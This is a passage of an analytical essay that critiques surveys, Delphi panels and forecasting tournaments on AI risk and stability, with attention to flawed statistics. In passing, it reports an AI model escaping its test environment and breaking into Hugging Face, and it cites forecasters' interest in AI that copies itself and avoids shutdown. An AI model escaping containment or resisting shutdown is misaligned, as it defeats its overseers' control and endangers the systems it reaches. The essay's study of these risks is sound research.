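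Kilian and colleagues state that there are 47 conditions, but their results table has 46. The lower figure fits their own count of the combinations. Four dimensions have four conditions and ten have three, which gives:

4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544

The researchers asked how likely each condition was and what overall impact it would have on society and security. They received 79 surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many respondents found harder to judge. The two sets of scores therefore come from partly different groups of people.

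Respondents came from universities, AI companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI, defence and intelligence organisations, and online forums on AI safety. They rated their own knowledge as basic, intermediate or expert. Answers varied much more within the basic group than within the other two.

These are some of the average scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

| Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
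|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 88 | 45 |
| AI arms race | 86 | 67 |
| AI that seeks influence and resources | 84 | 65 |
| High-level AI in under 20 years | 78 | 42 |
| One laboratory or government programme has the leading system | 75 | 38 |
| Companies in several countries are level | 56 | 66 |
| Slow takeoff | 20 | 33 |
| International cooperation | 13 | 37 |

The respondents evidently took "impact" to mean harm, because worldwide cooperation on AI would otherwise deserve a high score. They also had only one number to cover every kind of stability.

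The scores also depend on who develops advanced AI first. The average impact was 20 if it was the United States, western Europe or their close allies, and 66 if it was a country elsewhere in Asia, a group that includes China and Russia. Specialists in Beijing would probably have given different scores.

### Likelihoods that add up to 151

The respondents rated the likelihood of three timelines for AI that can do most human cognitive tasks. "Under 20 years" scored 42, "20 to 40 years" 66 and "over 40 years" 43. These scores add up to 151, although the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 100 per cent.

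Part of the excess could come from overlap between the options. The definitions put the earliest option before 2040 and the middle one between 2035 and 2070, while "over 40 years" from 2022 means after 2062. An arrival in 2037 or 2065 therefore fits two options. But the overlap is very unlikely to explain the whole excess. Respondents would have to see at least a 51 per cent chance of arrival in those 13 or so overlapping years. Because the middle option scored 66 in total, that would leave at most 15 per cent for the 22 years from 2040 to 2062.

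The question about regions has no overlapping dates, and only one region can be the first to develop advanced AI, yet the three likelihoods were 78, 54 and 27, or 159 in total. The likelihoods add up to more than 100 in all 14 dimensions. That is legitimate in a few of them, since an arms race between countries and a monopoly of large companies could occur together. The average over all 46 conditions was 54, but it would have been 14 ÷ 46, or about 30 per cent, if the conditions in each dimension had been exclusive and the scores had been probabilities.

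A likely explanation is that many people chose the middle of the scale for anything that seemed possible, as some of Senator Lugar's respondents may have done with 50 per cent. If someone has no idea and so scores three dates at 50 each, their total is 150.

Dividing each score by 151 gives 28, 44 and 28 per cent, but these are not sound probabilities because they depend partly on how the organisers divided up the future. If they had split the middle period in two, and an unsure respondent had scored each half at 50, that period's share would have grown although nobody's opinion had changed. Asking each person to divide 100 points among the periods would have been better.

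### From separate scores to a map

Kilian and colleagues turned the survey into scenarios in five steps:

1. They averaged everyone's scores for each condition.
2. They paired the conditions and averaged the two impact scores and the two likelihood scores. For example, human-level AI has an impact of 74 and a competitive takeoff has 50, so the pair has 62.
3. They removed duplicate and inconsistent pairs.
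4. They calculated correlations between the dimensions and between the conditions.
5. They used k-means clustering to sort the pairs into groups with similar scores, and wrote a scenario for each group.

#### Averaging two conditions

The second step causes the most serious problem. Here is what it does to two speeds of takeoff and two kinds of relations between countries, using the impact scores from the survey:

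| | International cooperation (13) | Arms race (86) |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff (20)** | 16.5 | 53 |
| **Fast takeoff (88)** | 50.5 | 87 |

Going from a slow to a fast takeoff adds 34 points in both columns, because averaging halves the difference between 88 and 20 whatever the other condition is. The average therefore can't show that a fast takeoff adds more harm during an arms race than under cooperation. But that is a main reason for wanting cooperation, since countries that trust each other could stop and check a system that was improving too quickly.

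A pair's average can't be higher than the higher of its two scores, so averaging can't show that two conditions are worse together than the worse one is alone. Cross-impact analysis captures such interactions with its influence scores, and a survey can capture them by asking about the two conditions together.

The same limit applies to the invented futures. Future A roughly matches a single leading developer and an arms race, whose scores average 80.5. Future B matches several evenly matched companies and an arms race, whose scores average 71. The 9.5-point gap would be the same if the countries were cooperating, although a single leader is presumably much less frightening to countries that trust it.

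Averaging likelihoods creates a different error by overstating the chance that conditions occur together. A fast takeoff scored 45 and an arms race 67, so the pair scores 56. If these scores were probabilities, the chance of both would be at most 45 per cent, because two things can't happen together more often than the less likely one happens. If the two were independent, it would be 30 per cent. The error grows with the number of conditions. A typical scenario with 14 conditions would average about 54, although any exact combination out of 15 million must be extremely unlikely.

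#### Counting the pairs

Ritchey gives a formula for the number of pairs to check: multiply the numbers of conditions for every two dimensions and add up the results. For this study that is:

(6 × 4 × 4) + (40 × 4 × 3) + (45 × 3 × 3) = 981

A small group can check 981 pairs, which is much easier than checking 15 million scenarios. But Kilian and colleagues report that 1,120 pairs were left after they had removed the redundant and inconsistent ones. Pairing all 46 conditions with each other, even those in the same dimension, gives only 1,035 pairs, so their total must count some pairs more than once.

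The paper's only example of an inconsistent pair is a condition matched with itself. It is unclear whether the researchers also removed real contradictions, such as a fast takeoff to superintelligence in a world where AI barely improves. If they didn't, their map lacks the main benefit of morphological analysis.

#### Correlations near 0.99

Some of the correlations look very strong. Kilian and colleagues report 0.994 between the main type of risk and the main technical risk, and 0.993 between race dynamics and who develops the AI. They take such figures as signs that changing one part of the system could affect another.

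Before comparing dimensions, the researchers averaged the conditions within each one. The three timeline options, for example, have an average likelihood of 50, which doesn't show whether people expect advanced AI soon or late. The researchers also don't state how many values each correlation is based on, which matters because correlations based on very few values are often strong by chance. Two values per dimension always give a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, unless one dimension's values are equal. With three values, about 9 per cent of unrelated pairs would show a correlation stronger than 0.99, positive or negative, by chance. Fourteen dimensions make 91 pairs, so about eight would show a correlation that strong even if all the dimensions were unrelated.

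The correlations may instead compare the answers of all 42 or 79 respondents. Chance is then unlikely to explain a high correlation, but the cause could be that some people give high scores to everything. Even a reliable correlation between ratings would only describe opinions, so it couldn't show that an arms race changes who develops advanced AI.

### The four scenarios

The clustering led to four scenarios:

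| Scenario | What happens | When advanced AI arrives | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward and AI stays weak, but cyberattacks increase | After 2062 | Low impact, moderate likelihood |
| Accelerating Change | Several blocs compete, and large companies gain power over states | 2042–2062 | Among the more plausible |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | General abilities emerge from many AI agents interacting across networks | 2042–2062 | Low impact, moderate likelihood |
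| Emergence | A fast takeoff occurs in a non-Western state during an arms race | Before 2042 | Very high impact, somewhat unlikely |

Emergence resembles Future A, and the study's concern about it is understandable. But its conditions are grouped together mainly because they received similar scores, not because anyone judged that one would lead to another. In the scenario, the takeoff probably happens outside the West because respondents gave an Asian lead a high impact score, but their likelihood scores favoured the United States and Europe, by 78 to 54. A minister who read only the scenario might think the experts expected the most dangerous AI to come from Asia.

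Accelerating Change also has an odd combination of features, with fairly good safety standards and governance amid fierce competition. Kilian and colleagues welcome such surprises because other scenario studies rarely include them. The surprises can help planners imagine a wider range of futures, but nobody can tell which ones reflect an insight and which are accidents of the scoring.

They answer such criticism by saying they wanted to explore the breadth of plausible futures, not predict a particular one. They told respondents to judge each condition separately and described the task as a ranking. This is a good reply to the complaint about the total of 151, since rankings don't have to add up to 100.

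It works less well when they use the scores as forecasts, which requires real probabilities. They describe the 66 for "20 to 40 years" as "almost 70 percent probability", compare it with earlier surveys, and conclude that specialists have become less inclined to expect a fast takeoff.

The simplest results are the most trustworthy. Respondents rated the impact of three kinds of relations between countries, giving an arms race 86, isolation 60 and cooperation 13. These differences are probably too large to come from quirks in how people used the scale. A government could reasonably conclude that this group considered an AI arms race very dangerous, without accepting the later steps.

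### Scenarios without scores

A later study used morphological analysis without collecting ratings. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes five scenarios. In Plateau, AI reaches technical limits. In Big AI, a few American companies dominate. In Diplomacy, governments cooperate after serious incidents. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete, and in Take-off, AI rapidly improves itself. Each scenario has two endings.

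The team started with 25 factors and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer. This gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the team then ruled out pairs and triplets of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or not useful for policy, and grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines.

The factors have much clearer definitions than the 2022 conditions. A "clear front-runner" is at least a year ahead of every competitor. A safety agreement counts only if it is binding and includes at least 20 countries or regions, among them the United States, the EU and China. A panel could use definitions like these to assign probabilities to Futures A and C, because people could later check whether the conditions were met.

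The exclusions are more questionable. One rules out an escalating race between the United States and China before AI can greatly speed up AI research, on the grounds that governments would not treat AI as a national security priority until then. But Frelinger and Mueller see the danger in governments expecting an overwhelming advantage, which they can do years before the technology exists. The nine factors also have no obvious place for a Chinese developer more than a year ahead, although RAND had based its exercise on China reaching AGI first.

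Another exclusion removes futures in which AI cannot greatly speed up its own research and nobody knows how to keep very capable systems aligned with their developers' goals. The reason is that alignment matters less when AI is weaker. Applied strictly, the exclusion would rule out the world of 2025 and apparently the Plateau scenario. The team presumably meant to treat such futures as a single case instead of dropping them.

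The four exclusions the centre lists would leave 210 of the 512 combinations. Reducing the set to ten therefore depended mostly on the team's judgement about which differences mattered to policymakers. That is not necessarily a fault, but the systematic check shaped the scenarios less than the method's name suggests.

Twenty experts, none with direct ties to industry, commented on the drafts in writing and in online discussions. The centre calls this process Delphi-inspired, but it lacked a Delphi panel's statistical summary and, at least in the discussions, its anonymity. The process did preserve a disagreement that an average would have hidden. The team had assumed that a state-backed arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some experts expected a long, tense stand-off, so the Arms Race scenario now has an ending for each view.

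Storylines can also include interactions that averaged scores leave out. The Diplomacy storyline starts with international cooperation and leads to two different outcomes. In one, a global licensing system makes AI safe but lets a few firms control the market. In the other, trust breaks down and AI safety becomes a new cause of rivalry between great powers. Anyone considering Future C can use the storyline to see how verified limits might fail, which an impact score of 13 for "cooperation" could not show.

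Readers can't tell how many of the 20 experts found a scenario likely, how bad they thought it would be for crises or arms races, or how much they disagreed. The centre considered giving likelihoods but decided against it so that policymakers would take each future seriously. But a government with a limited budget has to set priorities, so its officials will estimate the likelihoods themselves, probably without writing them down.

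British officials made much the same choice. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how morphological analysis cut 32 combinations to 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The current scenarios have scores from 1 to 5 on matters such as security and global cooperation. These scores describe what each future contains, not how likely or harmful it is, so nobody has to add or average them.

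### What has happened since

The 2022 judgements about timing look poor in hindsight. Respondents gave a likelihood of 27 to AI staying about as capable as it was then, and 33 to a slow takeoff with a possible slump in progress. The Government Office for Science reports that the length of software tasks leading systems could complete with a success rate of about 50% grew from roughly four minutes of work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

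Respondents favoured roughly 2042 to 2062 for the arrival of AI that can do most human cognitive tasks, which now also looks late. In three of the five British scenarios, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030. Balancing Act, in which such AI arrives after 2062, is hard to take seriously as a basis for planning.

Plateau, one of the 2025 storylines in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, has also turned out to be wrong. In it, progress levels off by late 2026, which hasn't happened. This doesn't count against the whole set, since *The future of AI* never claimed that Plateau was likely. Because Plateau's events are dated, planners can see that it has failed and give more attention to the other storylines.

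The earlier arrival matters for stability because the 2022 respondents rated the impact of "under 20 years" at 78 and "over 40 years" at only 34. They also considered the earlier arrival less likely, so if they were right about the harm but wrong about the date, the danger is greater than they expected.

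## A three-round Delphi of 272 experts on AI risks

Respondents to the 2022 survey scored each possibility separately, so the likelihoods of three mutually exclusive timelines added up to 151. A much larger study has since avoided this problem by giving each expert 100 points to divide among the possible outcomes. Between September and November 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. The main finding of MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is that, for 18 of the 24 risks, the experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years.

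The researchers' list includes AI races, the concentration of power, and weapons, and they also asked how vulnerable armed forces are. They didn't ask directly about stability.

### How the rounds worked

Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy. The researchers sent 826 invitations to people on their own list or recommended by participants, and 163 took part. The other participants came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. Of the 272 participants, 214 finished all three rounds.

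Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about. Dangerous capabilities were rated by 120 people, weapons and cyberattacks by 84, power centralisation by 80, competitive dynamics by 68 and environmental harm by 34.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which nobody takes further measures aimed specifically at AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The experts also rated the vulnerability of 14 economic sectors and seven kinds of actor, such as AI developers and users. They then rated how responsible each kind of actor was for dealing with each risk.

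Between rounds, participants saw charts of the group's answers, the other experts' anonymous comments, and an AI-written summary of those comments. This feedback was much more detailed than the medians and quartiles Dalkey's students usually saw, and some experts said it changed their minds. One had thought schools and universities were minimally vulnerable to risks from interacting AI agents, but switched to "highly vulnerable" after reading the comments. Another did not change their view of regulators' responsibility for AI-assisted scams, arguing that blaming regulators would be like holding judges responsible for crimes.

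Later questionnaires came pre-filled with each expert's earlier answers. This saved the experts a lot of work, but it also made keeping an answer the easiest choice. An unchanged rating may mean that the expert considered the objections and rejected them, or only that the expert was tired.

### The five most severe risks

The researchers ranked the risks by average severity. These are the top five, with the average chance of catastrophe by 2030:

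| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | About 17% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5 and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons development, that could lead to mass harm through misuse or a failure of the AI itself. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to gain an advantage.

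The 95 per cent intervals are 15.1 to 27.5 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, 12.1 to 24.8 per cent for power centralisation, and 8.9 to 18.1 per cent for false information. The researchers calculated these intervals by repeatedly drawing new panels at random from the real answers, so they show how much each average depends on who happened to take part. The intervals overlap too much to rank the risks. The true chance of a risk could also be far outside its interval if the experts share a mistake.

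Mitigations cut the figure for competitive dynamics by more than half, and the figures for dangerous capabilities, weapons and power centralisation by about two-fifths. The figure for environmental harm fell less, from 17 to 12 per cent, according to PPC Land. No figure fell below 5 per cent.

These reductions are hard to interpret. The researchers kept the description of the mitigations short to avoid steering the experts, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. The reductions were statistically significant for all 24 risks, as one would expect when people are asked to imagine a greater effort to reduce those risks. One expert wondered how much of the typical shift was just a habit of subtracting a round number.

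The large fall for competitive dynamics may reflect hopes about companies more than about countries. One participant suggested that developers could ease competition by setting up a jointly owned insurer that would impose minimum safety standards on all of them. The same person was less certain about what could be done internationally.

### A million deaths, 100 billion dollars and dictatorship

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, has published the full severity scale, which covers ten kinds of harm. An outcome is catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs at least 100 billion dollars, creates a total surveillance state or brings "authoritarian lock-in", meaning a dictatorship that nobody can remove. Human extinction is in the same category. If an outcome could involve several kinds of harm, experts were to rate it by whichever reached the highest level.

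Financial loss is the easiest way for a harm to be rated catastrophic. One expert noted that if a million software engineers on 100,000 dollars each lost a year's pay, the 100-billion-dollar loss would count as catastrophic even in a future that was good for society overall. Others thought a catastrophe was already under way because, in their view, AI-assisted scams or cyberattacks already cost over 20 billion dollars a year, or over 100 billion across the five-year period.

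After testing the questionnaire on six people, the researchers had raised the financial threshold from 10 to 100 billion dollars because existing damage from some risks already exceeded the lower figure. But the level below still ends at 10 billion, so a loss of 50 billion fits neither level, as one participant noticed.

Public accounts of the study left out much of this. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw a one-in-five chance of AI acquiring dangerous abilities with weapons or doing harm "that could kill millions". The experts gave no separate probability for deaths. Neil Thompson, one of the study's authors, told MIT Sloan that risks at this level would be considered intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. That comparison is persuasive if the experts had a million deaths in mind, but much less so if many were thinking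 of fraud losses spread across the world economy.

For a study of stability, the scale would erase the very distinctions that matter. Suppose an invented expert gives these chances of catastrophe in the three futures, and no two of the outcomes can happen together:

| Outcome | Future A | Future B | Future C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war kills over a million people | 2% | 8% | 1% |
| Permanent dictatorship | 9% | 1% | 1% |
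| Financial loss over $100 billion, nothing worse | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Total "catastrophic" | 12% | 12% | 12% |

The expert fears a dictatorship in A, a war in B and a large financial loss in C, but the three futures count as equally dangerous on the MIT scale. Giving a separate probability for each kind of harm would take more of the expert's time, but far less than trying to work out afterwards which harm the expert meant by 12 per cent.

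Average severity hides more still. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the researchers number the levels from 1 to 5 and multiply each by its share of the points:

*E* = Σ *s* × *p*ₛ, summed over the five levels *s*

A risk that is certain to do substantial harm, which for deaths means between 1 and 99, averages 3. A risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm also averages 3, although it may well kill over a million people. This probably explains why false information is in the top five with a 12.8 per cent chance of catastrophe, while misaligned AI (systems that act against human goals) is not, despite a chance of about 17 per cent. Someone mainly concerned with avoiding the worst outcomes should use the probabilities and ignore the averages.

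It is also unclear what the harm is being compared with. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes instead of AI alone. If they would change little, AI may have become associated with dangers that would exist anyway. Some participants had a similar worry, and one asked whether to measure harm in absolute terms or against a world without AI. An organiser could ask for the chance of a nuclear crisis both with and without a given AI development, and report the difference.

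### Experts who rate their own fields

The published probabilities are means, which a few very worried experts can raise considerably. The researchers report that the experts disagreed most about how many points to give the catastrophic level, so the typical expert may well have been less worried than the means suggest.

The experts rated only what they knew, and people often specialise in a danger because it worries them. The researchers name this as a possible source of bias, and add that worried people are more likely to volunteer for such a survey. They also concede that their experts have no record of accurate forecasting, and that forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, though for much larger death tolls.

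The bias matters most when comparing risks, because the scores come from different groups of people. If only nuclear strategists rated crisis stability and only political scientists rated domestic stability, a minister who saw −3 for the first and −1 for the second could not tell whether the gap came from the expected outcomes or from how the two professions assign scores.

Everyone on the panel answered one question, which asked them to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the choices of 26.8 per cent, and power centralisation among those of 23.5 per cent. Both also rank near the top for severity. But overreliance on AI came eighth among the concerns and only 20th for severity, so the specialists seem to have been less worried about it than the full panel. The two questions differ too much for their answers to measure the bias. Asking a random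 tenth of the panel to rate every risk would have been a better test.

The panel has other gaps. About 79 per cent of participants who gave a region were from Europe or North America, and 8 per cent were from Asia. Only 12 people worked for governments and nine for leading AI companies. Eighty-four claimed expertise on weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm, but a malware specialist may know very little about how leaders behave in a nuclear crisis.

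### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Anyone who reads that 18 risks each have a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe will wonder about the chance of at least one. The researchers didn't ask, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high. Simple arithmetic shows how little the separate figures reveal. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

Several of the 18 risks have probabilities well above 10 per cent, and using the published figures raises the chance of at least one catastrophe to about 92 per cent. At the other extreme, every catastrophe might happen only in futures where dangerous capabilities also cause one. The chance of at least one would then be 21.5 per cent. It can't be lower than that, because 21.5 per cent is the largest figure for any single risk.

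The true probability is probably well below the figure for independent risks, because a single disaster could count under several headings. Suppose a company rushing to beat its rivals releases a model without proper checks, and terrorists use it to make a pathogen that kills two million people. That one event would count as a catastrophe under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities and weapons. Participants noticed the overlap. One gave governance failure a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe because it leads to races and unsafe releases.

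If the risks share a cause, the chance of at least one catastrophe can be much lower than if they were independent. For example, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that governments lose control of AI development. If they do, each of the 18 risks has an even chance of causing a catastrophe, and if they don't, none of them can. Each risk still has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but the chance of at least one is almost exactly 20 per cent.

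This uncertainty also affects the estimated value of mitigations. With them in place, five of the 18 risks stand at 11 or 12 per cent. Even if the other 13 were as low as 5 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 72 per cent if the risks are independent, but it could be as low as 12 per cent if they overlap completely. Mitigations might therefore reduce the chance from 92 to 72 per cent in the first case, or nearly halve it, from 21.5 to 12 per cent, in the second. Asking the experts one more question, about the chance of any AI-related catastrophe, would have been more useful than all these calculations.

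### Races, concentrated power and vulnerable armies

Competitive dynamics sounds like the risk closest to arms race stability, but it covers companies as well as states and concerns the release of unsafe AI. A state could build hundreds of missiles because it feared a rival's AI without adding to this risk. The experts' comments are more useful here than the score. After reading the others' reasons, one expert concluded that cutting corners could cause severe accidents and raised their estimate. The same expert added that commercial competition and international tension might each make the other worse. This claim about how two factors influence each other would fit more naturally in a cross-impact matrix than in a list of separate dangers.

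Power centralisation is the closest the study comes to rating domestic stability, but the experts interpreted it in very different ways. One described AI companies selling personal data to a government that uses it for surveillance. Another worried that dominant firms would drive promising start-ups out of business, and gave points to the "severe" level because investors could lose up to 10 billion dollars. The 18 per cent covers both concerns, so it is not an estimate of the chance of a coup.

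The weapons category has the same fault on a larger scale. The researchers acknowledge that it ranges from a state's autonomous weapons programme to a lone criminal with an ordinary AI tool. Someone who thinks AI will make crime much worse and someone who expects it to make nuclear forces vulnerable could give the same answers.

The experts rated national security among the three most vulnerable sectors, along with information and finance. They gave the sector, which includes the armed forces, median ratings of 4 to 5 out of 5 for vulnerability to dangerous capabilities and to weapons and cyberattacks. One participant called the vulnerability "compound", because armed forces are targets of AI-enabled attacks and their own AI failures could also set off an international crisis. Whether that harms crisis stability depends on details the survey didn't cover, such as which systems are hacked.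 A hacked early-warning system might give a state a reason to fire first, unlike a hacked payroll system.

The researchers say the experts agreed on these high ratings. They count a rating as a consensus if at least 90 per cent of answers are within one point of the median and a majority chose the median. (They define that majority as over 60 per cent in their methods, but as over 50 per cent in the supplement.) By this rule, 81 per cent of the ratings for particular actors with a median of "extremely vulnerable" reached consensus, compared with 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

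Some of that contrast comes from the rule. When the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half the experts must have answered exactly 5, so the majority test is nearly met already. A median of 3 can occur with far fewer experts answering 3. If 45 per cent say 2, 10 per cent say 3 and 45 per cent say 4, all of them are within a point of the median, yet the rating fails because only 10 per cent chose it. The panel may really have agreed more about extreme cases, but these percentages exaggerate how much.

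The panel's view of AI is also dated. One participant thought it conservative to expect that by 2030 leading systems would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours. By February 2026, leading systems could already complete 12-hour tasks about half the time. In July, Axios reported that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. A fourth round now might produce quite different numbers for dangerous capabilities.

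### A policy Delphi on European AI rules

The researchers distinguish disagreements in their results that are mostly about facts, such as whether a sector is exposed to a risk, from those that are largely about values, such as whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for what its customers do. Better evidence could settle the first kind but not the second. The policy Delphi is meant for disagreements about values.

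Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used a Delphi panel to study the future of AI rules in Europe. They invited 203 specialists in 2024; 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. Participants rated statements about the future from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for desirability, and explained their answers in writing.

The statement closest to Future C was that strong global institutions or treaties for governing AI would exist by the end of the decade. About 86 per cent of respondents thought this desirable, but only 28 per cent, or six people, thought it likely. Ojanen and colleagues call this a "desirability-probability gap" and also found one for citizen participation in AI policy. RAND's 1964 automation panel gave suspiciously similar scores for whether a policy was desirable and whether it would happen. These respondents distinguished the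 two, which a panel must do to rate Future C without marking it down for being improbable.

The study's measure of consensus is weaker. Ojanen and colleagues add up the shares of the two most popular neighbouring scores, and call the result a low consensus at 60 per cent, a medium one at 70 and a high one at 80. On the likelihood of global institutions, they record a low consensus towards "unlikely" because 68 per cent chose "neutral" or "unlikely". But 59 per cent chose "neutral" or "likely", which is almost enough for a low consensus in the opposite direction. Both totals are this high because so many experts chose "neutral".

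The study found little conflict, although a policy Delphi is designed to bring it out and the authors say they had expected more. The makeup of the panel is one likely reason, because the method can't reveal a disagreement if one side has hardly been invited or hasn't replied. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second, so it means little that 80 per cent of respondents rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation.

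The design also gave participants who disagreed no chance to answer each other. Ojanen and colleagues did not show participants the full first-round results or ask them to reconsider, and they let new people join for the second round. They reasonably wanted as many perspectives as possible, but without an exchange of arguments, the study could not show which objections people could answer.

The written comments showed that respondents who gave similar numbers for the overall risk from AI had different risks in mind. Some meant harm to society in the next few years, and others meant threats to human survival. A panel on stability could easily split in the same way, with one group thinking of election interference and another of nuclear war, and both scoring the future at −3.

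### Answers in real time

The MIT panel's three rounds took three months, and AI can change a good deal in that time. A real-time Delphi has no rounds. According to i2Insights' *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis* (2026), participants can see the group's results as soon as they submit their own answers, and can change those answers whenever they like.

The drawback is that people see different feedback depending on when they reply. In the invented ratings of Future C for arms races, four experts gave +4 or +5 and three gave −4 or −2. The next person to submit a rating and look at the results would see a median close to +4 if the four optimists had answered first, but close to −4 if the three pessimists had. The order of replies alone could therefore pull an undecided expert towards either view.

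An organiser can reduce the problem by hiding the results until, for example, half the panel has replied. The software that i2Insights describes also lets researchers stop people from answering again until everyone has responded, which restores separate rounds. Keeping a dated copy of every answer would help too. If six experts lowered their rating of Future A in the same week, the organiser could check whether they had just read a colleague's argument or the news.

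## Forecasting tournaments and repeated panels on AI

A Delphi panellist who gives a bad answer loses nothing by it. In a forecasting tournament, the organisers ask questions that later events will settle, score every answer and reward the people who did best. A common rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability *q* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

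score = (*q* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 30 per cent likely and says so has an expected score of (0.3 × 0.7²) + (0.7 × 0.3²) = 0.21. Answering 50 per cent raises the expected score to 0.25, and answering 0 per cent raises it to 0.30.

The rule works badly for existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or permanent collapse. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that feedback on such forecasts comes slowly and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Very different forecasts also get almost the same score. If no catastrophe happens, a forecast of 3 per cent scores 0.0009 and one of 0.4 per cent scores 0.00002. One careless answer about next year's oil price would change a forecaster's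 overall score far more than this difference.

### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to avoid this problem in 2022 by rewarding persuasion as well as accuracy. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants, about half specialists and half superforecasters. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the design encouraged participants to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For distant events, participants also had to predict each other's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring that the 2024 nuclear survey also used.

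*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the main stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. Next, each group merged with one of the other type, debated again and submitted new forecasts. Finally, participants read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts once more.

The median AI specialist gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave about 2 per cent. For human extinction caused by AI, Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives medians of 3 and 0.38 per cent, almost an eightfold gap. The gap between experts and superforecasters on nuclear catastrophe was fivefold.

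Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They suggest that people look for support for what they already believe when nobody will check their forecasts for decades. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried the others were. The difference between near and distant forecasts is weak evidence, because someone who honestly expected the danger to come late would answer in the same way.

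Josh Rosenberg and colleagues then ran a smaller, more intensive debate, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists concerned about it. Again, neither side moved far. The sceptics ended with a median probability of 0.12 per cent for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the concerned group ended with 20 per cent.

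The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But they expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between their forecasts by only about one percentage point.

The two groups came much closer on a longer and broader question. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance that AI would do severe harm within 1,000 years, through extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group saw a 40 per cent chance. Much of their disagreement was therefore probably about how soon the harm would come. A panel that rates Future A without giving a date could mistake a disagreement about timing for one about whether a dominant AI leader is dangerous at all.

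### Which forecasts came true

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual results on AI:

| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
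| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Each of the four results alone favours the specialists' view of that progress by a factor of only two to four. If the results were independent, together they would favour it by about 65 to 1. But the rapid improvement of language models contributed to all four, so they resemble the linked seed questions that made Cooke's calibration scores unreliable.

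Specialists had no such advantage on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast change in their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

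The typical member of each group did no better than a simple forecast that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's.

The institute also checked whether participants' short-run scores correlated with their views of long-run risk, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. This was a weak test for AI, because the scores also depended on forecasts about hydrogen prices, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. But the result gives no support for using such scores for performance weighting on existential risk.

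### A panel that keeps answering

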